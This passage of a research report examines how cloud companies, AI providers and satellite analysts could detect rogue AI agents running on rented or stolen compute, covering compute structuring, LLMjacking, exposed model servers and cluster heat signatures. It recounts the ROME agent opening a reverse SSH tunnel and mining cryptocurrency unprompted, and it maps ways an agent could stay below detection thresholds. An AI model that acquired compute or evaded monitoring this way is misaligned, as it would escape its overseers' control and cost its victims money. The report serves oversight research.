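Compute structuring means splitting one large computing job across accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from finance, where criminals break up large transactions to avoid reports to the authorities. Seferis and Fist concluded that cloud companies could probably catch an AI developer who used this tactic to hide a training run.

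A developer could split a training run into parts and run them one after another, each continuing from the partly trained weights from the previous part. It could also run the parts at the same time in different places and have them exchange updates. Or it could make the training look like other work, such as inference or a weather simulation.

Their method uses a job's total number of operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its servers. The company labels the job as training if all three exceed set limits, and as "potentially training" if only one or two do. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations well below the legal reporting threshold, at 10²⁴ for a threshold of 10²⁶, so that pieces of a larger run still count.

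The company then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. Disguising a training run doesn't help much, because a developer can add misleading activity but can't remove the operations that the training requires.

The plan depends on Seferis and Fist's expectation that fewer than ten cloud companies will be able to host frontier training. It also depends on those companies knowing who their customers are and reporting large jobs to one another or to a central body, which they do only partially at present. Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on real cloud records. They base their conclusion on what training physically requires, which is a fairly strong argument for large training runs.

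An acknowledged weakness of this method is that it would no longer connect the parts of a frontier model if developers learned to train them almost independently. Normally, copies of a model that train together exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step, which is 2 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. Experiments with small models have cut this communication by a factor of about 500, which would still leave an average of 4 gigabytes per step for the trillion-parameter model. At one step every 20 seconds, a training run would move about 17 terabytes a day between sites, which a cloud company could easily see.

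Inference already has this property, and even agents that talked to one another constantly would exchange little data. If a thousand agents each wrote 30 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, and shared every word with the group, they would produce about 10 gigabytes a day, less than some households use to stream television.

The limits that Seferis and Fist suggest would also miss most inference. One is a total of 10²⁴ operations per job. An H100 or H200 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so an eight-GPU server would take about four years to reach that total. The other is a speed limit, which they would set so that training a frontier model took at least three to four years, or roughly 800 to 1,100 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the 90 servers of a thousand-agent population ran as separate jobs, each would fall far below both limits, and the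 company would never add them up. If a customer rented all 90 as one cluster and the company treated them as a single job, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. An inspector would then find that the job was not training, and might close the case.

So the argument mostly doesn't apply here. Ansari describes a simpler approach, proposed by Egan and Heim, in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours regardless of what the chips are doing. They would raise warnings as a customer approached a regulatory threshold, without looking at code or data. But a hundred agents running a large model on H200s need only about 72 GPUs, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch a great many ordinary businesses.

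### Must cloud companies know their customers?

Any system that adds up a customer's use has to know which accounts belong to that customer. Banks have to verify a customer's identity before providing a service, which is called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. Seferis and Fist write that cloud companies must already do the same, but a name and a working credit card are much weaker evidence of identity than what a bank requires.

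The United States came close to a general rule that American cloud companies must verify the identities of their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for the rule, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed regulations in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the regulations final. The proposal also relied on an older order from 2021, so the revocation didn't formally end it, but its status since then is unclear. Ansari regards the 2023 order as a working precedent for KYC in cloud computing, but this seems overstated because the regulations for carrying out the requirement weren't final when the order was revoked.

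The same order required reporting of clusters that had fast networking and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. A hundred thousand agents running a large model on H200s would need about 71,000 GPUs, so even a single cluster running all of them would have stayed below the threshold.

Newer American rules focus on China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of advanced chips, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. In November 2026, BIS announced a rule meant to stop this (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

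The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those countries. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, so details may change.

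"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work between them. With that much computing, a population could run about a thousand agents on a large model, or roughly 6,000 to 20,000 on a small one.

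A rogue AI has no headquarters, and the rule doesn't require cloud companies to check whether a customer is a person. It could still help indirectly, because cloud companies now have a strong legal reason to find out who ultimately owns each large customer and how much that customer uses across linked sites. A shell company with no real owner might fail these checks, though it may never face them if it rents only a few dozen GPUs.

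A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) also requires KYC as one of its conditions for exporting certain chips to China and Macau. The buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Here too the government is concerned with which country a user comes from.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes know-your-customer checks and reviews of computing logs in a plan for pausing AI development worldwide. But like most proposals in this area, the plan is aimed at large training runs.

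### Privacy and cost

A common objection to KYC for cloud customers is that it conflicts with privacy law. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank cited by Goemans and colleagues, made this case in 2024. Supporters such as Seferis and Fist reply that cloud companies can report large jobs under coded identifiers instead of legal names, and that they already hold the figures a regulator would want. These are good answers for frontier training, because a regulator would receive a few numbers about a few very large customers.

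They work less well for rogue inference, where those numbers would look ordinary. To learn more, a company would have to examine what its customers were doing, and what it can examine depends on the service. If the company runs the model itself and sells access, it can scan requests automatically and keep only those that a precise filter flags. If the customer rents the hardware and runs its own model, the company would have to look inside the rented machine.

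Goemans and colleagues think checks on rented hardware might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. They question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Seferis and Fist mention chips that could prove what kind of job they had run while keeping the data private, and cite an estimate that building this into hardware would take two to four years.

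False alarms are another problem. Seferis and Fist are willing to accept more false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, so inspecting some innocent ones wouldn't be a great burden. This reasoning fails for inference, which has far more customers. Each inspection takes up staff time and may annoy someone who has done nothing wrong, and a cloud company that inspected too many customers would lose some to competitors.

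Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals to keep the number of inspections down. A company might inspect selected logs only when a filter flags dangerous content and the customer's inference jumps at the same time, and it could exempt verified customers who have a legitimate explanation. This is probably the most practical of the proposals. It would be most likely to catch agents that are attacking someone using a model the cloud company hosts. Agents that run their own model, do ordinary freelance work and pay their bills might never trigger either signal.

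### Large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces

How much a company can tell about a customer varies a great deal. The largest clouds have big security teams and many years of experience with fraud. Some neoclouds, which are smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs, have very little of either. GPU marketplaces match renters with owners who have chips to spare. The marketplace handles the account and the payment while a stranger owns the machine, so each has only some of the information about the renter.

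In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which rates GPU clouds, describe four months of tests on 32 clusters from 25 companies. They used publicly known weaknesses, and on several clusters they could see information about other customers. At one company, a series of mistakes let them run code in another customer's environment, which they demonstrated with a second account of their own. Most of the problems came from outdated software or wrong settings. The companies fixed the problems or confirmed that they were doing so.

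One of the mistakes showed how much a neocloud can record. A company had accidentally given the testers access to monitoring data for all its customers, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The data covered each customer's GPU use, storage and project names, as well as the number of requests for customers running vLLM, a common program for serving language models. The company could therefore have recognised language-model inference without reading the prompts or responses. It could also see some of its resellers' customers, whom a cloud company might otherwise know only as part of the reseller's account.

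Not every customer allows this. The leading AI companies generally rent bare machines and restrict the neocloud's access to them, partly because they don't trust its security. This arrangement makes a customer much harder to monitor, and it is normal for a serious AI company to ask for it.

The large clouds aren't better in every respect, as Microsoft's Azure passed some of the version checks that Nanos and colleagues ran and failed others. But Microsoft and Google pay outsiders six-figure sums for reporting the most serious flaws, while Together is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know of that pays for such reports. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 30 November 2026) lists recent breaches at the smaller AI providers Lightning AI and Fireworks, and at a cloud service belonging to the US Air Force.

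After the attack on Hugging Face, Ilya Sutskever warned that rogue agents would next try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*. Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, urged neoclouds to improve their security and urged companies with strong security models to help them.

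The prediction is plausible, but it goes further than the evidence from July, when the agents were looking for answers to a test and kept running on OpenAI's computers. Palisade thought the main obstacle to replication would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, and a badly secured neocloud has thousands of such GPUs in one place.

A takeover would leave different traces from a rental. The agents wouldn't need to pass a fraud check or pay a bill, but they would be using machines that belonged to someone else and that a paying customer might want. Many of the GPUs in the exposed monitoring data were idle. Work on an idle GPU wouldn't slow anyone down, so its renter might not notice. But its usage would jump from zero to full load, which anyone watching the usage graph could spot far more easily than one more customer running a language model.

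## How has unauthorised use of cloud GPUs and AI services been noticed?

Bills, firewall alerts and decoy servers have exposed most of the publicly known cases of unauthorised use of cloud GPUs and AI services. Monitoring the processors themselves has exposed far fewer. A rogue AI that paid for its computing and contacted no suspicious addresses would avoid most of what gave these intruders away.

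### The ROME case

A team affiliated with Alibaba built ROME, an agent that writes software and carries out other multi-step tasks. The team trained it partly through reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever worked. ROME practised in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where it could run commands. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how some of ROME's activity reached beyond the sandboxes.

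Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from a team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team assumed it was an ordinary security fault, such as a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

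The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The odd traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs also showed that ROME had started the tool calls that led to the traffic, though it had not been told to make these calls and did not need them for its tasks. Without the logs, the match in timing might not prove much, because an agent in training runs code constantly.

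In one instance, ROME opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel is an encrypted connection that starts inside a network and lets an outside machine send commands back in, so it gets past firewalls that only block incoming connections. ROME also used some of the project's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

The firewall flagged the traffic, but the paper doesn't mention anyone noticing the computing. The mining took GPU time away from training and raised costs, yet the first sign came from security monitoring rather than the training curves, the graphs that track how well training is going. The paper doesn't report how many GPUs ROME used or for how long, so the mining may have been too small to show. Extra work is also harder to spot on GPUs already busy with training than on idle ones.

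If ROME had used the same GPUs to run a second copy of a model without contacting anyone outside, the firewall would have had nothing to flag. The team could connect the traffic to the agent because it had both the alerts and the agent's logs, but a cloud company that rented machines to a rogue AI would normally have only the traffic.

### Mining on stolen or unpaid cloud computing

People were mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts long before ROME. A mining program repeats a calculation an enormous number of times to find a result that earns coins. Most miners join a pool, a service that hands out the work and shares the earnings, so their machines have to keep contacting it.

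Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Charles O. Parks III in April 2024 over one of the larger known schemes to mine cryptocurrency on unpaid cloud computing. They said Parks opened numerous accounts with two cloud companies between January and August 2021, using various names and businesses. Parks persuaded the companies to grant larger allowances and delay billing, and used more than $3.5 million of computing without paying. The mining brought in a little under $1 million. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024.

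At $3 per GPU-hour, $3.5 million would keep about 200 GPUs running for eight months. If they were H200s, they could support roughly 280 busy agents on a large model. The companies asked Parks about the odd usage and the mounting debts, but Parks put them off for a while. Noticing the usage was evidently not enough to stop it, and the debts were much harder to explain away.

In January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old in Mykolaiv on suspicion of using hacked cloud accounts to mine more than $2 million of cryptocurrency. The police said that the suspect had been active since 2021 and had created more than a million virtual computers. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, the investigation began after a cloud company reported in January 2023 that customer accounts had been compromised. If both dates are right, the scheme had been running for at least a year by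 then.

Some miners use servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Microsoft (2026) describes attackers who ran commands through Kestra, a workflow automation program, and inspected the machine before installing XMRig, a free program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. Security software can recognise XMRig from its files and behaviour because so many criminals have used it.

### Would inference give off the same signals?

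| What exposes miners | Would AI inference show it too? |
|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | Only if the agents didn't pay |
| Unexplained charges on a customer's account | Yes, if the agents were using someone else's account |
| Well-known mining software | There is no close equivalent, because programs such as vLLM run on a great many legitimate servers |
| Constant contact with a mining pool | Not if the agents had their own weights; agents that relied on a company's model would constantly contact that company |
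| Processors busy day and night | Often, but the same is true of many paying customers |

Mining in a rented data centre is suspicious partly because it loses money. Parks's mining earned less than 30 cents for every dollar of computing at the companies' prices. Few honest customers would accept that loss, so a cloud company that finds a miner can reasonably assume something is wrong. It can't assume the same about a customer running a language model, because that is one of the main reasons people rent GPUs.

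Mining and AI also need different machines. Monero's designers made it practical to mine on ordinary processors, so a miner can profit from a hijacked web server or office computer that would be useless for running a large model. The large number of cryptojacking victims is therefore weak evidence of how many machines a rogue AI could use.

### LLMjacking

LLMjacking means using someone else's paid or exposed AI model service without permission. Often the intruder has stolen an API key, a long password that lets a program use a company's account with an AI service. The account's owner then pays for the requests the intruder sends to the model.

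The security company Sysdig discovered LLMjacking in 2024. Later that year, its report *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, nearly three times the company's earlier figure. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found actual fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and that some organisations' charges reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders.

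Charges are the obvious warning. Google says LLMjacking can cause a large jump in charges within hours, whereas cryptojacking uses resources gradually. But someone has to be checking the account to notice. At $100,000 a day, a bill takes ten days to reach $1 million, so some victims either reacted slowly or lost less each day over a longer period.

Account logs can give an earlier warning. Sysdig saw attackers use stolen cloud credentials to switch on AI models the victim had not been using. In some of Google's cases, intruders created new access keys after breaking into an employee's account. A company can set an alert for either event, regardless of the size of the bill.

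A rogue AI could cost its victim much less than these criminals do. The very active agent that Bollinger and colleagues describe costs about $75 a day, counting only the text it writes. At that rate, $100,000 a day would pay for more than 1,300 such agents, or fewer if the cost of the text they read is included. Ten of them would add $750 a day. A small firm would probably notice that on its bill, but it would add only 1.5% to the bill of a company that already spends $50,000 a day on AI.

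SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign in which a group of AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. Thieves also sell access to others. Techzine reported on Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a criminal supply chain in which one group scanned for exposed AI services and others checked and sold the access. Resellers in that campaign charged 40 to 60% less than the retail price, according to a Techzine article on Google's September findings. The same article reports that average market prices for AI accounts doubled in 2026. Resale makes attribution harder because requests from several unrelated buyers can arrive through one victim's account.

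### Exposed model servers

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own server gets no AI bill that an intruder could drive up. The intruder still uses processing time and electricity, so the owner might notice slow answers or a hot machine.

Many such servers are open to strangers. Sysdig reports that researchers have counted about 175,000 publicly reachable installations of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, in more than 130 countries. An agent that used one would not need to install anything or copy weights, since the model is already running. The count doesn't show how many have a GPU good enough to run a capable agent, and some may be decoys.

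Security researchers set up decoys, called honeypots, that imitate exposed AI servers and record who connects. GreyNoise logged 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). In an overlapping period, Pillar Security recorded 35,000 in Operation Bizarre Bazaar, or 972 a day. These totals measure interest in AI servers, not successful thefts. GreyNoise's analysts thought most of the activity was reconnaissance.

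Some visitors wanted a model to power their own agents. Zenity Labs caught three operators doing this between March and May 2026. Two were running autonomous penetration-testing tools, which look for ways to break into systems, and the third was using OpenAI's coding agent Codex with instructions meant to suppress refusals. On 12 June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to do the reasoning for an automated hacking tool.

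The most detailed example came from the security company Symantec, whose decoy captured an agent's full instructions during the summer. As Poireault reported in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the agent was supposed to find exposed models and use them to plan further attacks, taking up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It had about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet, stealing databases and managing a botnet. Under a directive called "Skynet", the model was to keep finding and infecting targets and installing mining software without asking permission.

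The agent was discovered because it used somebody else's model. According to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, its operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt, expecting a real model to carry it out. Whoever runs the model an agent uses for planning can see its plans. Symantec's researchers could read the goal, the tools and the tricks for overcoming a model's refusals, none of which would show in a graph of GPU use.

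A day later, the model received a request from a different address to decode a hidden script. The script was written to install the XMRig miner, hide it and erase logs.

People wrote this agent's instructions and stood to profit from them, so it was not a rogue AI in the sense used here. The decoy never ran the agent's tools, so the capture does not show that the agent worked, and the figure of 100,000 actions is a limit in its instructions, not a count of actions taken. But the case shows that criminals are already trying to run agents on other people's models, and that a fake server can detect them before any victim complains.

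### The inference chokepoint

Symantec's decoy worked because the agent had to send its reasoning to a server it didn't control. Bollinger and colleagues similarly argue that, across the industry, agents that rely on the most capable models depend on a few providers, which they call the inference chokepoint. A cybersecurity director they interviewed called monitoring traffic to those providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today."

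How much anyone can see depends on where the agent and its model run. The paper describes four configurations:

| Configuration | Where the model runs | Who can see what the agent does | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted agent that an organisation runs for itself | With a commercial AI provider | The provider sees the model's requests; the organisation sees the agent's actions | Almost nothing, unless someone leaves a dashboard or log file exposed |
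| Agent built into a software product | Wherever the product's vendor arranges | The vendor, for all its clients; each client gets a filtered view of its own use | The vendor's general security, and any list of components it publishes |
| Hybrid agent, with tools and memory on a local machine | With a commercial AI provider | The provider sees the requests; the machine's owner can see the actions | Connections to the provider's known addresses |
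| Fully local agent with open weights | On the operator's own hardware | Anyone with deep access to that machine | Close to nothing |

The argument is strongest for the hybrid agent. Its machine normally looks up a provider's internet address before connecting, and anyone with access to network records can see both the lookup and the connection. The content is encrypted, but the provider can decrypt and record it unless a business customer has switched off the logging of requests and replies, which some providers allow.

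Agents that run open weights on rented GPUs are an important case for rogue AI, but they don't fit neatly anywhere in the table. No AI provider would be watching them, but a cloud company would still have their account and payment details. The paper treats fully local agents as having no billing relationship with anyone, which would not be true of these agents.

### How much could anyone learn from the traffic?

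The interviewees were less confident about distinguishing a rogue agent's requests from the rest of an AI provider's traffic. So many developers now send automated requests that high volume alone is weak evidence of a rogue agent. According to the paper, anomalies are likely to stand out only when their scale or timing is unusual. One interviewee suggested looking for accounts that are active around the clock, though many companies' coding agents also run continuously.

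A security engineer said of earlier attempts to flag unusual server or browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that." In this engineer's experience, hand-written lists of known threat patterns had worked better. This is a serious problem for detecting rogue AI, because analysts can write a good signature for XMRig after seeing it thousands of times, but they have no confirmed rogue AIs to base one on.

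Another interviewee, a software engineer, thought trying to distinguish agents from people by their technical traces would be futile, since both increasingly use the same devices and websites. The engineer advised treating agents like human intruders and watching for harmful behaviour, whoever is behind it. That seems sensible for catching attacks, but it wouldn't help much with finding agents before they do harm, which is when people would most like to find them.

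Stolen accounts make the traffic even harder to interpret. If an agent uses a victim's key, the provider sees requests from an established customer with a good payment record. Relay servers also hide the source of requests. A network observer near the agent sees a connection to the relay, and the provider sees requests from the relay's address. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 relays that mask malicious AI activity from China. Businesses use the same kind of server legitimately to store answers and reduce their AI bills. The provider can still read requests sent through a relay, so its own checks are more useful here than an outsider's view of the traffic.

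### Agents that bring their own model

An agent that runs an open-weight model avoids the chokepoint, and no AI provider can ban it.

Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group with links to China, ran AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into, as Ticong reported in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (2026). This used the victim's computing and reduced outside monitoring. According to Techzine, the group used open-weight models to evade monitoring by commercial services.

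Open weights also remove some of the safeguards that can expose misuse. The operators in Symantec's case had to include elaborate text to persuade a commercial model to cooperate, and a provider can search for that text. Many people have published modified open models that need much less persuasion. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 collections of such models, in which the original versions complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests and the modified ones with 80%.

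Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees thought that models on consumer hardware were too weak to matter much in the near term. One called the reasoning of models on machines costing less than $5,000 "extremely limited." This judgement is already dated, because the paper came out before Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a home graphics card. With larger hardware, an agent could use Kimi K3.1 Pro. The chokepoint probably still covers agents that need the very best model available, but an agent that can manage with a model a few months older can avoid it.

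The agent would lose some convenience because it would need its own GPUs, which would expose it to the other observers again. A group that sets up GPUs in a victim's cloud account avoids the AI provider but still adds to the victim's bill. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* describes attackers running unauthorised workloads at a victim's expense in this way.

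### The cases nobody found

All of these cases are known because someone detected them, so they are a poor sample of what has happened. Imagine 100 intrusions into companies' AI accounts, half by people who run up huge charges and half by people who spend very little. If victims discover 90% of the expensive intrusions and 4% of the cheap ones, the record will contain 45 expensive cases and two cheap ones. Anyone who studied it would conclude that intruders nearly always spend wildly, and might recommend watching for spikes in the bill, which would miss all 50 of the cheap intrusions. (The numbers are invented, but the bias is real.)

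Google's figures probably have this problem because they come partly from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that companies hire to investigate break-ins. A company is much more likely to call in investigators over a $1 million loss than over a slightly high bill. Criminal cases are an even narrower sample, since police need a suspect they can identify and a loss worth prosecuting.

Even when someone notices an incident, the public may not hear about it. The public knows about ROME because its developers matched the alerts to the agent and described the embarrassing result in a paper. Another team might have tightened the firewall after the first alert without learning the cause, or might have found the cause and kept quiet.

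Decoys correct some of this bias because they don't depend on a victim noticing an attack. *Proof Over Prediction* says that Zenity's decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts and fill a gap that monitoring customers' systems can't. But decoys only catch those who look for exposed servers, and an agent that rented its GPUs or ran on hardware bought for it would have no reason to look for them.

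## How large must a dedicated cluster be before it shows from outside?

A purpose-built cluster starts to stand out in satellite images at roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of about 1 megawatt could be mistaken for a hospital or a hotel, and one of about 100 kilowatts fits in a shipping container. These figures are for clusters that nobody is trying to hide, and the evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin.

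### Why heat gives away a cluster's size

Nearly all the electricity that enters a cluster becomes heat, so a cluster that draws 10 megawatts has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. Encrypting the data or disguising the workload doesn't change this.

The heat also builds up quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a building for 10,000 H100s would cover roughly 2,000 square metres. If the ceiling were five metres high and all the heat went into the air, the room would warm by nearly one degree Celsius every second. The owner therefore needs equipment to move the heat outdoors, and this usually stands beside the building or on its roof.

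Small clusters can use ordinary air conditioners. Larger ones often use chillers, which work like very big refrigerators. They cool the water that absorbs heat from the servers, and release that heat elsewhere. An air-cooled chiller blows outdoor air over hot coils. A water-cooled chiller sends its heat to a cooling tower, where fans draw air through warm water and some of the water evaporates. Evaporation removes a lot of heat, so cooling towers suit large sites.

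Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that the massive chillers protecting billions of dollars of equipment are hard to hide. That is true of the giant sites in Epoch AI's database, but a rogue AI population might need only a far smaller site.

### Estimating power from fans and permits

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team first tries to estimate a site's power, because it can then work out the site's computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is one of the best clues to a site's power.

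| Equipment | How analysts recognise it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | Other big buildings have them too |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | The fans show up only in very sharp images |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes beside the building, without fans | Some sites have too few to carry their full load |
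| Substation | An open concrete yard with transformers and cables | It may serve the neighbours, or stand indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | Many sites get their main power from elsewhere |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. They used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. To estimate the power of the computers, they multiply this capacity by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the result by 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power of the whole site, including the cooling.

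One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Data centres also normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications list the number of generators and the power of each. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, drawn from different kinds of evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

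Most estimates are less certain than the Omaha one. Epoch AI expects its figure for computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a site it estimates at 100 megawatts will usually have between about 70 and 140. Larger mistakes happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

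Newer chips do more computing per watt, so even an accurate power estimate doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts to run its computers. For late 2028 it projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts. At those rates, 10 megawatts would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about 23,000 in 2028. A cluster could therefore gain much more computing power without becoming easier to see.

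These methods work best when somebody already knows roughly where to look. Epoch AI finds sites through announcements, news reports, databases and social media posts, as well as satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings they found to a known Amazon site in Indiana. While studying a Meta site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. But nobody would announce a rogue cluster as such, and if it were in an unremarkable building, there might be no well-known data centre nearby to draw researchers to the area.

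In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by 3 December the share had reached 46%. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and acknowledges that many smaller ones, under 100 megawatts, could add up to a lot of computing, so the owners of the rest aren't necessarily hiding it.

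Some big sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, because each square metre will produce more heat.

### What thermal images add

An ordinary satellite image can show that a building has cooling units, but not whether they are running. A thermal camera can show which ones are warm. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, that shows which rooftop chillers and transformers were active. SatVu did not name the facility, as *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* points out, which makes the image harder to check against the owner's records.

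Drones can do the same from closer up. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a survey of the Vineland data centre campus in March 2026. One 50-megawatt building had all its rooftop cooling in place and a reported start date of October 2025, but the thermal review showed that it wasn't operating.

SatVu and SynMax sell this kind of information, and both examples are large sites whose locations people already knew. A 12-metre container would be only three or four pixels long in an image like SatVu's. Its cooling units might show up as a warm spot, but so would any shop's air conditioning. An analyst also can't tell from heat alone what a computer is calculating. SatVu's picture shows a bitcoin mine, and an AI cluster of the same power would give off just as much heat.

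A data centre might be easier to find if it also warmed the land around it. An earlier study reported average warming of about 2 °C, reaching 10 kilometres away, but a study led by Jiawei Jing found almost none. Jing's team compared 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo with images of control sites, according to *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026). At night, when waste heat should be easiest to notice, the change in ground temperature was negligible directly over the buildings and under 0.3 °C across whole clusters of data centres. By day the sites were about 2 °C cooler than before, because their pale roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields they had replaced.

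Ten megawatts of heat spread over a 2,000-square-metre building is 5,000 watts per square metre, about five times the strength of bright midday sun. Spread over a square kilometre, it is only 10 watts per square metre, or about 1% of the sun's strength. Most of the heat also leaves in moving air, without warming the ground. To find a cluster by its heat, a satellite therefore needs images sharp enough to pick out the cooling equipment. Even then, the images would mostly be useful for checking a building that someone already suspected.

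### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what ordinary satellite images can show about two very large sites. At both sites, the images helped outsiders check what a company had said or was permitted to do.

Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The company announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", though the company also moved its completion date from 2025 to December 2026.

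The earliest image of the site is the most relevant to a rogue AI. It was taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, and shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. The yards could have been for almost anything. If nobody had announced the data centre, observers would have had little reason to suspect one until its cooling and power equipment appeared.

The other case is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that the AI company xAI built for 200,000 GPUs. The author identified its substations, cooling towers, chillers and gas turbines in satellite images. Epoch AI calculated its power to be between about 200 and 500 megawatts, a range that includes the 300 megawatts xAI had requested from the local utility.

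xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 on the site by April 2025. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra ones, and by October a satellite image showed 12. The author thinks satellite images could have revealed the extra turbines too. But someone commissioned the flight to look at this site, and a cluster that nobody suspects will not get that attention.

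The Federation concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site, where little changes outside. It also doubts that analysts could reliably find even a "hyperscale" data centre, one of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, without already knowing its location, because the buildings can look generic. This is a serious reason to doubt any claim that satellites will find every cluster above 10 megawatts.

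### From 10,000 chips down to 100

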